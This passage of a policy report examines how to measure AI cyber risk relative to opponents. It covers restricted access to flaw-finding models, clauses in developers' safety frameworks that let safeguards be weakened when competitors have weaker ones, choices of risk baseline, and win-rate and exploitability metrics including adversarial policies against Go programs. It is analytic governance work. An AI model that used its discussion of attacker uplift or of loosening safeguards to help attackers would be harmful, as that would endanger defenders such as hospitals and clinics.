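This policy is called differential access. For a model with modest abilities, the developer encourages as many defenders as possible to use it. For a more dangerous model, it checks who the users are and favors those whose work protects many others, such as software suppliers. For the most dangerous models, it admits only a few defenders by default. The developer has to judge how capable a model is, how important a group of defenders is, and whether they can use the model securely. A fixed threshold that kept a model from everybody would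 also keep it from the people who could repair the flaws it finds.

Anthropic applied a strict version in April 2026 with Project Glasswing. It gave about 50 partners access to its flaw-finding model, Claude Mythos Preview, and by June they had found more than 10,000 flaws, according to Davison (2026) in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*. Some partners released far more fixes than before. Anthropic reports that an update from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times the usual number. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd) reports that Anthropic later gave access to about 150 more organizations, and in October merged Glasswing with another program into a system with three levels of access.

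OpenAI's program, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026. Security professionals who verify their identity can use models that refuse fewer security tasks. In April, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model for security work. Glasswing started with a small group of selected organizations. OpenAI's program also admits individuals who pass its checks, so it can reach many more defenders but has to rely more on those checks to keep attackers out.

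### How long the head start lasts

The head start ends when attackers get a comparable model. Companies can refuse to let suspicious users run their models, but this no longer keeps attackers from a comparable model once there is an equally good open-weight one, which people can download and run themselves. Open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones by months rather than years. This lag is the interval between leaders and followers in Pilz and colleagues' model, and security depends on how much defenders fix before it ends.

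At their recent pace, open-source maintainers could fix only a small share of their reported flaws during a six-month head start. Between May 22 and November 2, they patched about 100 a month of the flaws Anthropic had reported. At that rate, the remaining 4,458 would take almost four years, and six months would be enough for about 600 of them, or 13%. The real backlog is smaller because some reports are mistaken, and maintainers may speed up as they use AI to write fixes. But Anthropic was also reporting more than 600 new flaws a month.

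A weaker model may be enough for attackers to target anyone who hasn't installed an update, because working out a flaw from its fix is usually easier than finding it in the first place. In that case, defenders' head start ends on the day the fix comes out. A program like Glasswing can ensure that a fix exists before attackers find the flaw themselves, but a customer who takes three months to install it gets little benefit.

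Organizations outside these programs still gain when their software suppliers take part. A clinic that uses common software and updates it automatically benefits much more than one that relies on custom programs or on old equipment whose maker has stopped issuing fixes. Under one proposal, a trusted operator would run the restricted model on outside organizations' systems and tell them what flaws it finds. These organizations would not need access to the model, but they would still need someone to fix the flaws.

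Open-source maintainers, by contrast, may have plenty of reports but too few people to deal with them. Anthropic says its own lack of staff to check findings is a bottleneck. In October it began offering maintainers free scans on request, and it has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to those who asked for everything. These maintainers get the information sooner but have to sort the real flaws from the false alarms themselves.

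Since October 26, curl has handled reports of low and medium severity in public so that more people can help assess and fix them. This also lets attackers read about a flaw before it is fixed. curl keeps more serious reports private, but over 90% of the reports it received in recent years were below that level.

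## Safety frameworks that compare a model with competitors' models

Early access helps defenders only until attackers get a comparable model, possibly from a competing developer. Some developers have therefore reserved the right to weaken their own safeguards if another company releases an equally capable model with less protection. These clauses compare a model with the other tools an attacker could use. The danger in an adversarial domain depends on how the model performs against defenders, so the clauses are not opponent-indexed measures, even though they depend on what others have done by a certain date.

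### The wording of the cyber thresholds

OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, though OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. A model reaches the High level for cybersecurity, which is below Critical, if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It might do so by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating both the search for useful flaws and their exploitation. OpenAI explains that such a model could upset the current balance between attack and defense. The danger therefore depends on both attackers and defenders, but the threshold doesn't require anyone to measure the balance between them.

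OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, has three tiers for cyberattacks. The top tier repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical level almost word for word, and the middle tier closely follows its High level. A model in the bottom tier gives help equivalent to "publicly available resources", and perhaps some technical help with known methods of attack. The document covers disasters starting at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

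Anthropic's main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no cyber threshold. The version that took effect in July sets thresholds for two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and for automated research. Anthropic sets out its tiers for cyberattacks in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with SB 53, a Californian law on transparency about catastrophic risks. In practice, Anthropic's generally available models block most cyber work, and vetted security professionals can apply for fuller access, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

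The cyber threshold in Amazon's February 2025 framework is entirely relative. It concerns "material uplift" beyond what attackers could get from public research or existing tools, such as internet search (quoted in Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*).

| Threshold | Stated capability | Words that refer to defenders | Words that refer to other tools |
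|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates whole attacks, or finding and exploiting flaws | "Reasonably hardened targets" | "Existing bottlenecks" |
| OpenAI, Critical | Exploits unknown flaws of every severity, or carries out new kinds of attack | "Hardened" | None |
| OpenAI, bottom tier | Helps with known methods of attack | None | "Publicly available resources" |
| Amazon | None | None | "Existing tools" |

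The companies don't date any of these references to defenders or other tools, although they use dates elsewhere. Besides its 2021 baseline for biological weapons, OpenAI compares the effect of AI on its own research with its researchers' 2024 baseline. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

The meaning of "existing bottlenecks" can change over time because the phrase has no date attached. A shortage of people who can find software flaws was a bottleneck in April 2025. If a competitor's model removes that bottleneck, a later model with the same ability would not, so read literally, the threshold might not count the later model as High. OpenAI doesn't seem to read it this way. In a post about preparing for High models, OpenAI described them as able to write working attacks on unknown flaws in "well-defended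 systems", or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. That description still refers to defenders but doesn't mention bottlenecks.

### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, and absolute risk is the total. Developers often prefer to estimate marginal risk because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence for estimating the total. The baselines Williams and colleagues list include a world without AI, human performance on the same task, the world in an earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model.

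The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack was 1% with the tools of 2021, is 4% with the models available now, and would be 4.2% after a new release. The risk after the release would be 3.2 percentage points above the 2021 baseline but only 0.2 points above the current one. Both figures are correct, but a company that reported only the smaller one would not reveal that the risk had quadrupled since 2021.

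*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), by Jide Alaga and Michael Chen, compares two baselines for measuring the risk a new model adds. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers' frameworks are inconsistent about which baseline they use. They warn that under a post-AI baseline, every new model may look safe while total risk rises to an unacceptable level. They recommend that developers name their baseline, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk before it gets too high.

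OpenAI uses both kinds of baseline in one framework. Its pre-AI baseline is that it tracks a category of risk only if the harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those of 2021. When its safety advisers later judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough, they also use a post-AI baseline by considering the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds.

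Other industries also compare new risks with existing ones, but usually to maintain safety standards rather than relax them. European transport regulators apply the principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones. Williams and colleagues point out that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had more deaths. They find a closer parallel in biology. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk, but those laboratories are supervised much more strictly than AI developers.

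### What the competitor clauses allow

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group in London, found that thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six of these organizations (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred in their frameworks, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models.

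The counted clauses vary widely in strength. Microsoft compares a model with currently available tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon's "existing tools" might include other companies' models. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025, but the new version let it adjust its security levels if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

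OpenAI gives the most detailed conditions. It may lower its safeguards only if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also:

- judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- announce the change publicly
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support this.

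The last condition would still allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards substantially. If a competitor's safeguards stop 20% of harmful requests and OpenAI's stop 95%, OpenAI could cut its own to 25% and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk would then prevent the cut, and the framework doesn't define what counts as a meaningful increase in that risk.

Meta builds the comparison into its threshold. Under its February 2025 framework, a model counts as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Suppose two companies release equally capable models in the same week, and either model is enough for an attack on a power grid. If one model were removed, the attack would still be possible with the other, so neither is critical by this test. Williams and colleagues note that it's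 unclear how Meta applies the test in practice, and Meta may not apply it as literally as it is worded.

Courts have dealt with harms that would have happened even without any one defendant's contribution. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some jurisdictions hold every owner liable. A developer that weakened its safeguards because a competitor had none might therefore still be liable. Its earlier safeguards would also make it hard to claim that it hadn't foreseen the risk.

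### How Anthropic changed its approach

Anthropic's policy has changed since GovAI's review. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. By 2025, the policy included an exception under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic's contribution to the risk would be small.

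In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with what Anthropic (2026) calls a comprehensive rewrite. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from its more ambitious recommendations for the industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic now treats competitors' behavior as a reason not to make a promise, rather than only as grounds for an exception to one.

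The new policy also has stricter rules for arguments about marginal risk. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If the industry-wide risk is high and the company relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards. It must also explain how the comparison affected its decision, what the benefits are and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision in addition to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

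These rules address part of Alaga and Chen's worry, because the company would have to report the total as well as its own addition. But the policy sets no limit on the total. It also only requires risk reports to cover the four kinds of danger for which it has thresholds, so the company could leave out cyberattacks.

Other commitments use competitors to raise standards. The April 2026 version of the policy describes three situations, two of which involve models that could automate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead, it will delay until it can show that the risk is contained or no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, Anthropic will match or exceed those safeguards, delaying if necessary. It will also try to match any competitor's safeguard that is much better than its own and affordable, though not necessarily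 by delaying.

These commitments don't cover a close race in which even one competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic then has no clear lead and can't say that all its competitors are careful, so neither promise to delay applies. The company says it remains free to pause anyway, but the argument for weaker safeguards is strongest in this situation.

### Competitors' tools and defenders' strength

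The gap model from the beginning of the report lets us compare a competitor clause with a measure based on defenders. Suppose a company is about to release a model that would give attackers a rating of 2000. The company can compare this rating with that of the best model attackers can already use without safeguards, or with the strength of the defenders those attackers would face.

| | Best unprotected model | Defenders | Attackers win with that model | Attackers win with the new model |
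|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong competitor, weak defenders | 1990 | 1800 | 75% | 76% |
| Weak competitor, strong defenders | 1600 | 2400 | 1% | 9% |

In the first case, a competitor clause would permit weaker safeguards, because the release raises attackers' chances by only one percentage point. A measure based on defenders would require action, because attackers win 75% of the time. In the second case, the new model is far better than anything attackers have, so a competitor clause gives no reason to weaken safeguards. But attackers would still succeed only 9% of the time, which is within the limit if society can tolerate a 10% success rate.

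The two comparisons are useful for different decisions. How much the company's safeguards can achieve depends on the competitor's model, while the seriousness of the situation depends on how strong the defenders are. In the first case, the company may be right that its own safeguards would barely help, but somebody still has to deal with attackers who win 76% of the time. Better defenses or a rule that binds both companies might do that. If the company applies only its competitor clause, it can feel justified in lowering its safeguards, but the clinics and small firms with weak defenses are no better off.

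Anthropic's safeguards include a comparison with other tools. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company blocks work such as writing exploits and testing whether a network can be broken into, but treats the search for flaws that other models or tools can already find as lower-risk. This is sensible if defenders have also used those tools and fixed what they found. Otherwise, a flaw that any tool can find may still let an attacker into a hospital, and comparing tools doesn't show which hospitals have installed the fix.

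### When one company's safeguards stop helping

The case for competitor clauses is easy to make when attackers are determined. Suppose 100 people want to use a company's model to break into networks, and 95 of them would switch to an equally good unprotected model if the company's model refused. The safeguards then stop at most five attackers. They also block legitimate security work, cost money, and may send honest customers to the competitor.

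Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the result could be worse than wasted effort, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company says this has not yet happened but is likely enough to prepare for. The argument is plausible, but it is also convenient for a company that sells frontier models, and any developer that considers itself careful can make it.

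Williams and colleagues accept that the basic idea is reasonable but argue that it depends on conditions that often fail. Attackers have to know about the unprotected model, and they may not if nobody has published its dangerous abilities. Switching to it also has to be easy. Running an open-weight model takes hardware and some skill that a popular chatbot doesn't require, so an attacker who already uses the chatbot may give up if it refuses.

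The two models must also be no more useful together than separately. Williams and colleagues think this condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. In the German phishing experiment, for example, researchers improved open models with sample emails from GPT-4o. A second unprotected model can therefore add risk even if it is no better than the first.

### Harm that grows with the number of users

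Some people would misuse whatever model they already have but would never look for another. Suppose one user in a million would run a scam if the chatbot on their phone allowed it. An unprotected model with 10 million users would have 10 such scammers. If a company with 100 million users then removed its safeguards, it would add 100 more, even though its model gave them nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

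The number of accidents also grows with the number of users. Williams and colleagues mention bad health advice and harm to users' mental health. A person who gets dangerous advice from one chatbot can still be harmed even if another chatbot would have given the same advice. In their example of loss of control over an AI system, two models each have a 1% chance of causing it, so the combined chance is nearly 2%, and it could be higher if the models helped each other.

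Competitor clauses therefore make the most sense for skilled attackers who compare tools and choose the best one. They make less sense for casual fraud and hardly any for accidents. OpenAI's condition about overall risk could account for this, but the company would have to estimate how many people would misuse its model without looking for an alternative.

### Comparisons that nobody can check

To use a competitor clause, a company has to establish how capable the competitor's model is, how good that model's safeguards are, and whether weakening the company's own safeguards would matter. All three are difficult to establish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections without determining whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold for them. A developer that can't be sure about its own model will probably know less about a competitor's.

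Public information is a poor basis for comparing models. A competitor's announcement may exaggerate what its model can do, or report tests that aren't comparable. The competitor may keep some of its safeguards secret, and some, such as checks on who may open an account, can't be seen in the model's answers. Williams and colleagues point out that mistakes about either capability or safeguards can justify weaker protection. A company under commercial pressure may be inclined to make these mistakes, because it is likely to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its competitors'.

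The difficulty is smaller for open-weight models, since anyone can download and test them. For closed models, companies can test each other's systems, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. A government body could also put several companies' models through the same test, as the UK institute did with three OpenAI models on its hardest simulated network. Such tests can compare capabilities fairly well, but they can't measure how well a company's monitoring catches attackers who use its service every day. Comparing safeguards would therefore still depend largely on what each company discloses.

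### Ten small steps

Even perfect comparisons would not prevent total risk from rising. Suppose each new model adds 5% to the risk that existed just before its release, and developers treat any increase under 10% as too small to matter. After n releases, the risk is 1.05ⁿ times what it was at the start.

| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|
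| 1st | 5% | 5% |
| 2nd | 5% | 10% |
| 5th | 5% | 28% |
| 10th | 5% | 63% |
| 15th | 5% | 108% |

Each release adds 5% and passes the 10% limit, but ten releases raise the total by 63% and fifteen more than double it. If developers compared each model with the starting point instead, the second release would already slightly exceed the limit. Each release could add only about 1% if the total increase over ten releases had to stay within 10%.

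This can happen without any developer behaving badly. The ten releases might come from five companies in one year, each correctly reporting that it added 5%. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic and add that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep". They distinguish it from a sudden race to the bottom, in which one company abandons its safeguards and the others follow at once to avoid falling behind. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor is aimed at the sudden race. It does much less against slow drift, because a company can keep that promise at every step while the total rises.

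Comparing every model with a fixed year solves the problem of drift but can create another problem in adversarial domains. A 2026 model is a far better tool for attackers than anything from 2021, so it will always look dangerous by that comparison, even if defenders have improved as much as attackers. The 5% in the example is an increase in risk, which already takes defenders into account. Developers who measure only how much better a model is than older tools will overstate the drift where defenders have kept up. A 2021 baseline works better where defenders have barely improved, as may be the case in biology, because the measured increases in capability and risk will be much closer.

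### The European code

Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Measure 4.1 of the code requires signatories to set clear and measurable thresholds for how much of each risk is acceptable, and to explain how these thresholds guide their decisions. This seems more like a limit on total risk than a comparison with competitors.

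The Code still allows some comparison. Williams and colleagues read Commitment 6, which covers security, as allowing developers to assess risk relative to open models. This is reasonable because guarding a model against theft achieves little if the thief can download an equally capable one for free. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether developers may use the same reasoning for safety measures, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests. The reasoning is weaker there because refusals also stop casual users who would never download a model.

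The Code also has a provision for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than another model. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it won't consider it necessary to update its regular report on a model that meets this standard. The provision reduces paperwork for models that qualify, whereas a competitor clause lets a company relax its safety requirements because a competitor's model is more dangerous. The governance framework has no competitor clause, but OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework does.

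### How to count defensive uses

All these rules concern what a model does for attackers, but the same model may also help defenders. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), what counts as an advanced capability today may become commonplace defensive practice. Developers have not settled how to include this defensive benefit in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

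In its risk reports, Anthropic has to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and those benefits can include defensive uses. OpenAI's reports on safeguards cover the ways a model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains, but not the benefits. However, OpenAI's guidelines for models at the High cyber level include contributing to better defensive tools and policies, alongside security controls and protection against misuse. Neither company specifies how much help for defenders makes up for a given amount of help for attackers.

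If the developer subtracts one from the other, the result depends on which options it compares, as these invented figures for one year show.

| | Break-ins the model enables | Break-ins it prevents | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release to everyone | 30 | 50 | −20 |
| Release to vetted defenders only | 2 | 40 | −38 |

General release would make the world safer than no release, but restricting the model to vetted defenders would prevent almost twice as many break-ins on balance. A safety case that compared general release only with no release would leave out the better option. The developer should therefore get credit only for the ten extra break-ins that general release prevents compared with restricted release, and those should be weighed against the 28 extra ones it enables.

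The calculation also depends on competitors' models. Suppose an equally good unprotected model is already available, and attackers would use it to carry out 28 of the 30 break-ins that the new model would enable. The new model then adds only two break-ins. But defenders could use the competitor's model too. If it let them prevent 45 of the 50 break-ins they would prevent with the new model, the new model would prevent only five more, for a net reduction of three. A developer that used the competitor's model to discount the harm but not the benefit would report a net reduction of 48.

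The figures for defenders are also much harder to obtain, since nobody can observe a break-in that didn't happen. The number of flaws found is a poor substitute. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that its partners had found many flaws, but that this had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. A safety case that counted every flaw found as a benefit would not have shown that shortfall.

A simple sum also treats all break-ins alike. Twenty fewer thefts of customer data don't obviously make up for a small chance of an attack that shuts down a national power grid. OpenAI's thresholds concern severe harm, so a safety case under them should count mainly defenses against attacks that severe. The people who benefit also may not be those who bear the risk. A large software company might use the model to prevent most of the 50 break-ins, while most of the 30 new victims are small organizations with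 no staff to use it.

Any such calculation will also go out of date as defenders change. In its governance framework, OpenAI promises to document the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold. For a cyber model, one such condition could be that defenders install fixes more slowly than expected. A developer that justified a release by assuming hospitals would install urgent fixes within a week would have to reconsider once it learned that they were taking three months.

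## What the cases share and which measures suit them

A developer can track how many days hospitals take to install urgent fixes to see whether they are falling behind. The same figure would be useless to a stock exchange, where investors still pay even though everyone updates quickly. The table compares the seven contests covered so far. It splits trading in two because speed races and bargaining do harm in different ways, and it leaves out competitor clauses because they are rules for developers rather than a contest.

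| Contest | Who opposes whom | How fast each side adapts | What the harm depends on | What people measure now | What a fixed threshold gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed races | Fast trading firms, each other | Typical openings shrank from 97 to 7 milliseconds in six years | The exchange's rules and how often prices jump | Response times and, rarely, failed orders | A limit in milliseconds goes out of date while investors pay as much as before |
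| Bargaining | A buyer's agent and a seller's | As fast as each owner switches to a newer model | The gap between the agents in their roles | Prices and profit shares in experiments | A good general score doesn't guarantee a good deal |
| Spam | Senders and email filters | Blacklists catch machines within hours, and senders find new ones | How much gets through, who responds and what filtering costs | Spam's share of email, AI's share of caught spam | Better writing adds little if the filter stops the message |
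| Payment fraud | Fraudsters and banks | Fraudsters adapt while banks wait weeks or longer for complaints | The number of attempts and the share that succeed | Losses per £100 spent | A detector can pass on old fakes and fail on new ones |
| Malware | Malware authors and detectors | New samples appear daily, and detectors improve only when someone updates them | How current the victim's protection is | Detection rates on recent samples | Almost any malware looks dangerous to an old detector |
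| Network attacks | Attackers and security teams | Better attacking models arrive within months, while some organizations keep default passwords | Whether anyone notices and responds in time | Success on simulated networks, mostly undefended | One score covers companies with good security teams and companies with none |
| Software flaws | People exploiting flaws and people fixing them | Attacks can start within days, while installing a fix can take months | How long users stay exposed | Flaws found, fixed and exploited | A high score doesn't show which side will use the model first |

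In payment fraud, malware, network attacks and software flaws, much of the harm falls on people who update late. A threshold based on the model alone doesn't account for the difference between their defenses and the up-to-date defenses of a bank.

People also tend to measure whatever is easiest to measure, such as caught spam or attacks on undefended networks. Better measures usually need data from the other side or from victims, which takes longer to collect.

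### Win rates between named systems

The simplest opponent-indexed measure is how often one system beats another. It requires access to both systems, a contest with a clear result and enough rounds to rule out luck. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had language models play each other at chess, poker and Werewolf, a game of deception. Each pair played 40 games of chess, half with each color. Poker depends much more on luck, so each pair played 20,000 hands, and the researchers dealt every sequence of cards twice, swapping the players' seats the second time. The ten models made 45 pairs, for a total of 900,000 hands.

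Swapping seats would be useful in bargaining too, where it separates an agent's skill from the advantage of being the buyer.

Network attacks are far more expensive to repeat than card games. On the UK institute's range, an attack by GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Ten attackers and ten defenders make 100 pairs, so running 40 such attacks per pair would cost about $670,000 and take about seven years of running time, though testers could run many attacks at once. Each pair's success rate, if near 50%, would still be uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way.

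### One rating for each system

Ratings summarize all these win rates as one number per system. Elo ratings use the gap model's formula. After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (S − p), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, p is the chance of winning implied by the ratings before the game, and K is a constant, often 16 or 32. With K at 32, a player who beats an equal gains 16 points, and one who beats a much weaker opponent gains almost nothing.

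Only the differences between ratings mean anything. In *Game Arena*'s chess results, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a rating of 1325 and OpenAI's o3 had 1009. The gap of 316 points predicts that Gemini would score 86% against o3, but the 1325 itself depends on *Game Arena*'s choice to set the lowest-rated model to zero. If an even weaker model joined, every other rating would rise, and a rule that required safeguards at 1400 could then apply to Gemini even though it played no better than before.

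Testers can prevent this by keeping one opponent unchanged and fixing its rating. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues got a rough external scale by playing the models against several levels of the chess program Stockfish. In cybersecurity, a preserved copy of a network and its AI defender could serve as the fixed opponent.

### Three systems in a circle

Suppose system A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time.

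| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | – | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| B wins | 30% | – | 70% | 50% |
| C wins | 70% | 30% | – | 50% |

All three win half their games, so they get the same Elo rating, and the formula predicts an even match between any two of them. Each prediction is off by 20 percentage points. A company that defends itself with B, and sees that A has the same rating, would expect to stop half of A's attacks but would stop only 30%.

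No other choice of ratings solves the problem. A 70% win rate corresponds to a lead of 147 points. If A is 147 points above B, and B is 147 above C, then A is 294 above C and should beat it 84% of the time, but A wins only 30%. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that ratings can reproduce a set of win rates only if the leads around every group of three add up to zero, and here the leads of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 442 points.

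Balduzzi and colleagues give a real example from the board game Go. One version of the program AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second version beat a program called Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings.

Their remedy gives each system two extra numbers, x and y. The predicted log-odds of system i beating system j (the natural logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing) become

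(r_i − r_j) + (x_i × y_j − y_i × x_j),

where r is the ordinary rating on a matching scale. If A, B and C have equal ratings and sit at equal distances around a circle of radius 0.99, this gives the correct 70% in every match. It also picked the right winner in all three Go pairings. But a regulator who wants one threshold now has three numbers per system, and the danger still depends on which opponent the system meets.

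### Who else is in the tournament

Adding a second copy of C to the circle changes the ranking. B beats both copies, so its average rises to 57%, while A loses to both and falls to 43%. B now looks like the best of the three, although no system has changed. An evaluator who tests several attackers against five security products could make the same mistake if three of the products use the same detection engine.

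Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging to handle copies. The method finds a mix of systems that no other mix can beat on average, and scores every system against it. In the circle, each system makes up one third of the mix. When a second C joins, the two copies share C's third, and all the systems still tie.

However, the evaluator can't choose the weights, a limitation Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) similarly criticizes the method for offering no way to give important tasks more weight. This is a serious drawback for safety testing. If the same attacks work on a hospital's network and a game company's, Nash averaging treats the two as copies, but a regulator would want the hospital to count for more.

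### How common circles are

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that circles are common among mediocre players and rare among the best. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height stands for strength and width for how much circularity there is at that strength. They prove that Go contains a circle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, each player uses its early moves to signal which strategy it is following, then wins or loses on purpose according to a prearranged list. Nobody plays Go like this, but the proof shows how large circles can be among players who aren't trying hard to win.

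"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" also reports tests with about 1,000 artificial players for each of several games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. As predicted, circles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A were smaller among the strongest players. If security contests followed the same pattern, single ratings would become more reliable as systems improved. But in Blotto, where each side divides its forces among several battlefields, the circles get larger as players get better. A security team that has to divide its attention among many possible entry points may be in a contest more like Blotto than chess.

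A very stable ranking can still hide a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. *CodeClash* (2025), a set of programming tournaments between language models, reports that pairs of models kept their order in over 98% of resampled results. That is good evidence that the researchers ran enough tournaments, but it doesn't rule out a circle, because running more tournaments wouldn't remove one.

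Even in Go, wins can run in a circle that includes one of the strongest players. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker trained to beat KataGo, a program much stronger than any human. It won over 97% of its games against KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. Yet most amateurs can beat this attacker, professionals beat amateurs, and KataGo beats professionals.

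Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against the idea that circles become rarer among the strongest players. The spinning top may still describe matches between players who are good all round. It is less likely to describe security, because a criminal whose method works against one bank doesn't need it to work against anyone else.

### Success against a best response

The Go attacker is an approximate best response to KataGo, meaning a strategy chosen to do as well as possible against that one opponent. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) uses best responses to measure how weak a system is in the worst case. A system's exploitability is the difference between the result perfect play would guarantee and the result the system gets against a best response to it.

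In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against one who chooses at random. A match between them would suggest that they are equally good, even though paper beats constant rock every time and no strategy beats random play on average. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the constant player's exploitability is 1 and the random player's is 0.

Finding the exact best response is impossible in most large games. Two-player no-limit poker, for example, has about 10^160 decision points. Testers therefore train an attacker against a frozen copy of the system. This gives only a minimum for the system's exploitability, since a better attacker might find more. Timbers and colleagues checked their method on very simple poker players whose true exploitability they could calculate. It found 99% of the exploitability of a player that acts at random, but only 69%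 for one that always calls. An older method found 65% and 99%, respectively. Testers should therefore use more than one kind of attacker.

KataGo's developer responded to the attack by training the program on positions like those it had lost, after which the original attacker never won. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, retrained that attacker against the improved program, and it won 92% of the time. They also ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns training against each other. The final defender won nearly all its games against the earlier attackers when it had enough time to search, but a newly trained attacker won 81% of its games at a moderate search setting.

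A test of a security product should therefore give the attacker time to study that product, which requires a lot of access. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position they liked, but few banks would let an outsider do that with their fraud detector.

### Costs, delays and losses

Timbers and colleagues point out that exploitability doesn't measure how much work it takes to learn to beat a system. A chess program that loses only to one brilliant line of play is as exploitable as one that always resigns. In Tseng and colleagues' experiments, retraining the attacker took 8% of the computing power used for the defense, and the attacker that won 81% of its games took less than 5%.

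Calculating a cost ratio like this requires knowing what both sides spend, and the ratio can mislead if the defender's work protects many targets. A $1 million fix that protects 100,000 clinics costs $10 per clinic, much less than the $168 an attacker might pay to attack one of them.

Time lags make attack and defense easy to compare because both are measured in days. Only loss rates measure the harm itself, but they are available only after the damage is done. They are also useless for a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, the kind of harm safety frameworks mainly aim to prevent.

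| Contest | Measure that suits it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Speed races | Investors' losses per pound traded | The exchange's record of failed orders |
| Bargaining | Prices against agents in current use, as buyer and as seller | Access to those agents |
| Spam | Share of messages delivered and the sender's cost per click | Test accounts at several providers |
| Payment fraud | Losses per £100 spent, alongside the number of cases | Prompt reports from victims |
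| Malware | Detection rate on the latest samples | A constantly updated collection |
| Network attacks | Success against old and new defenders, after time to study them | Preserved defenders and many repeated runs |
| Software flaws | Exposure window | Dates of first attacks and of installed fixes |

### Where opponent-indexed measures fail

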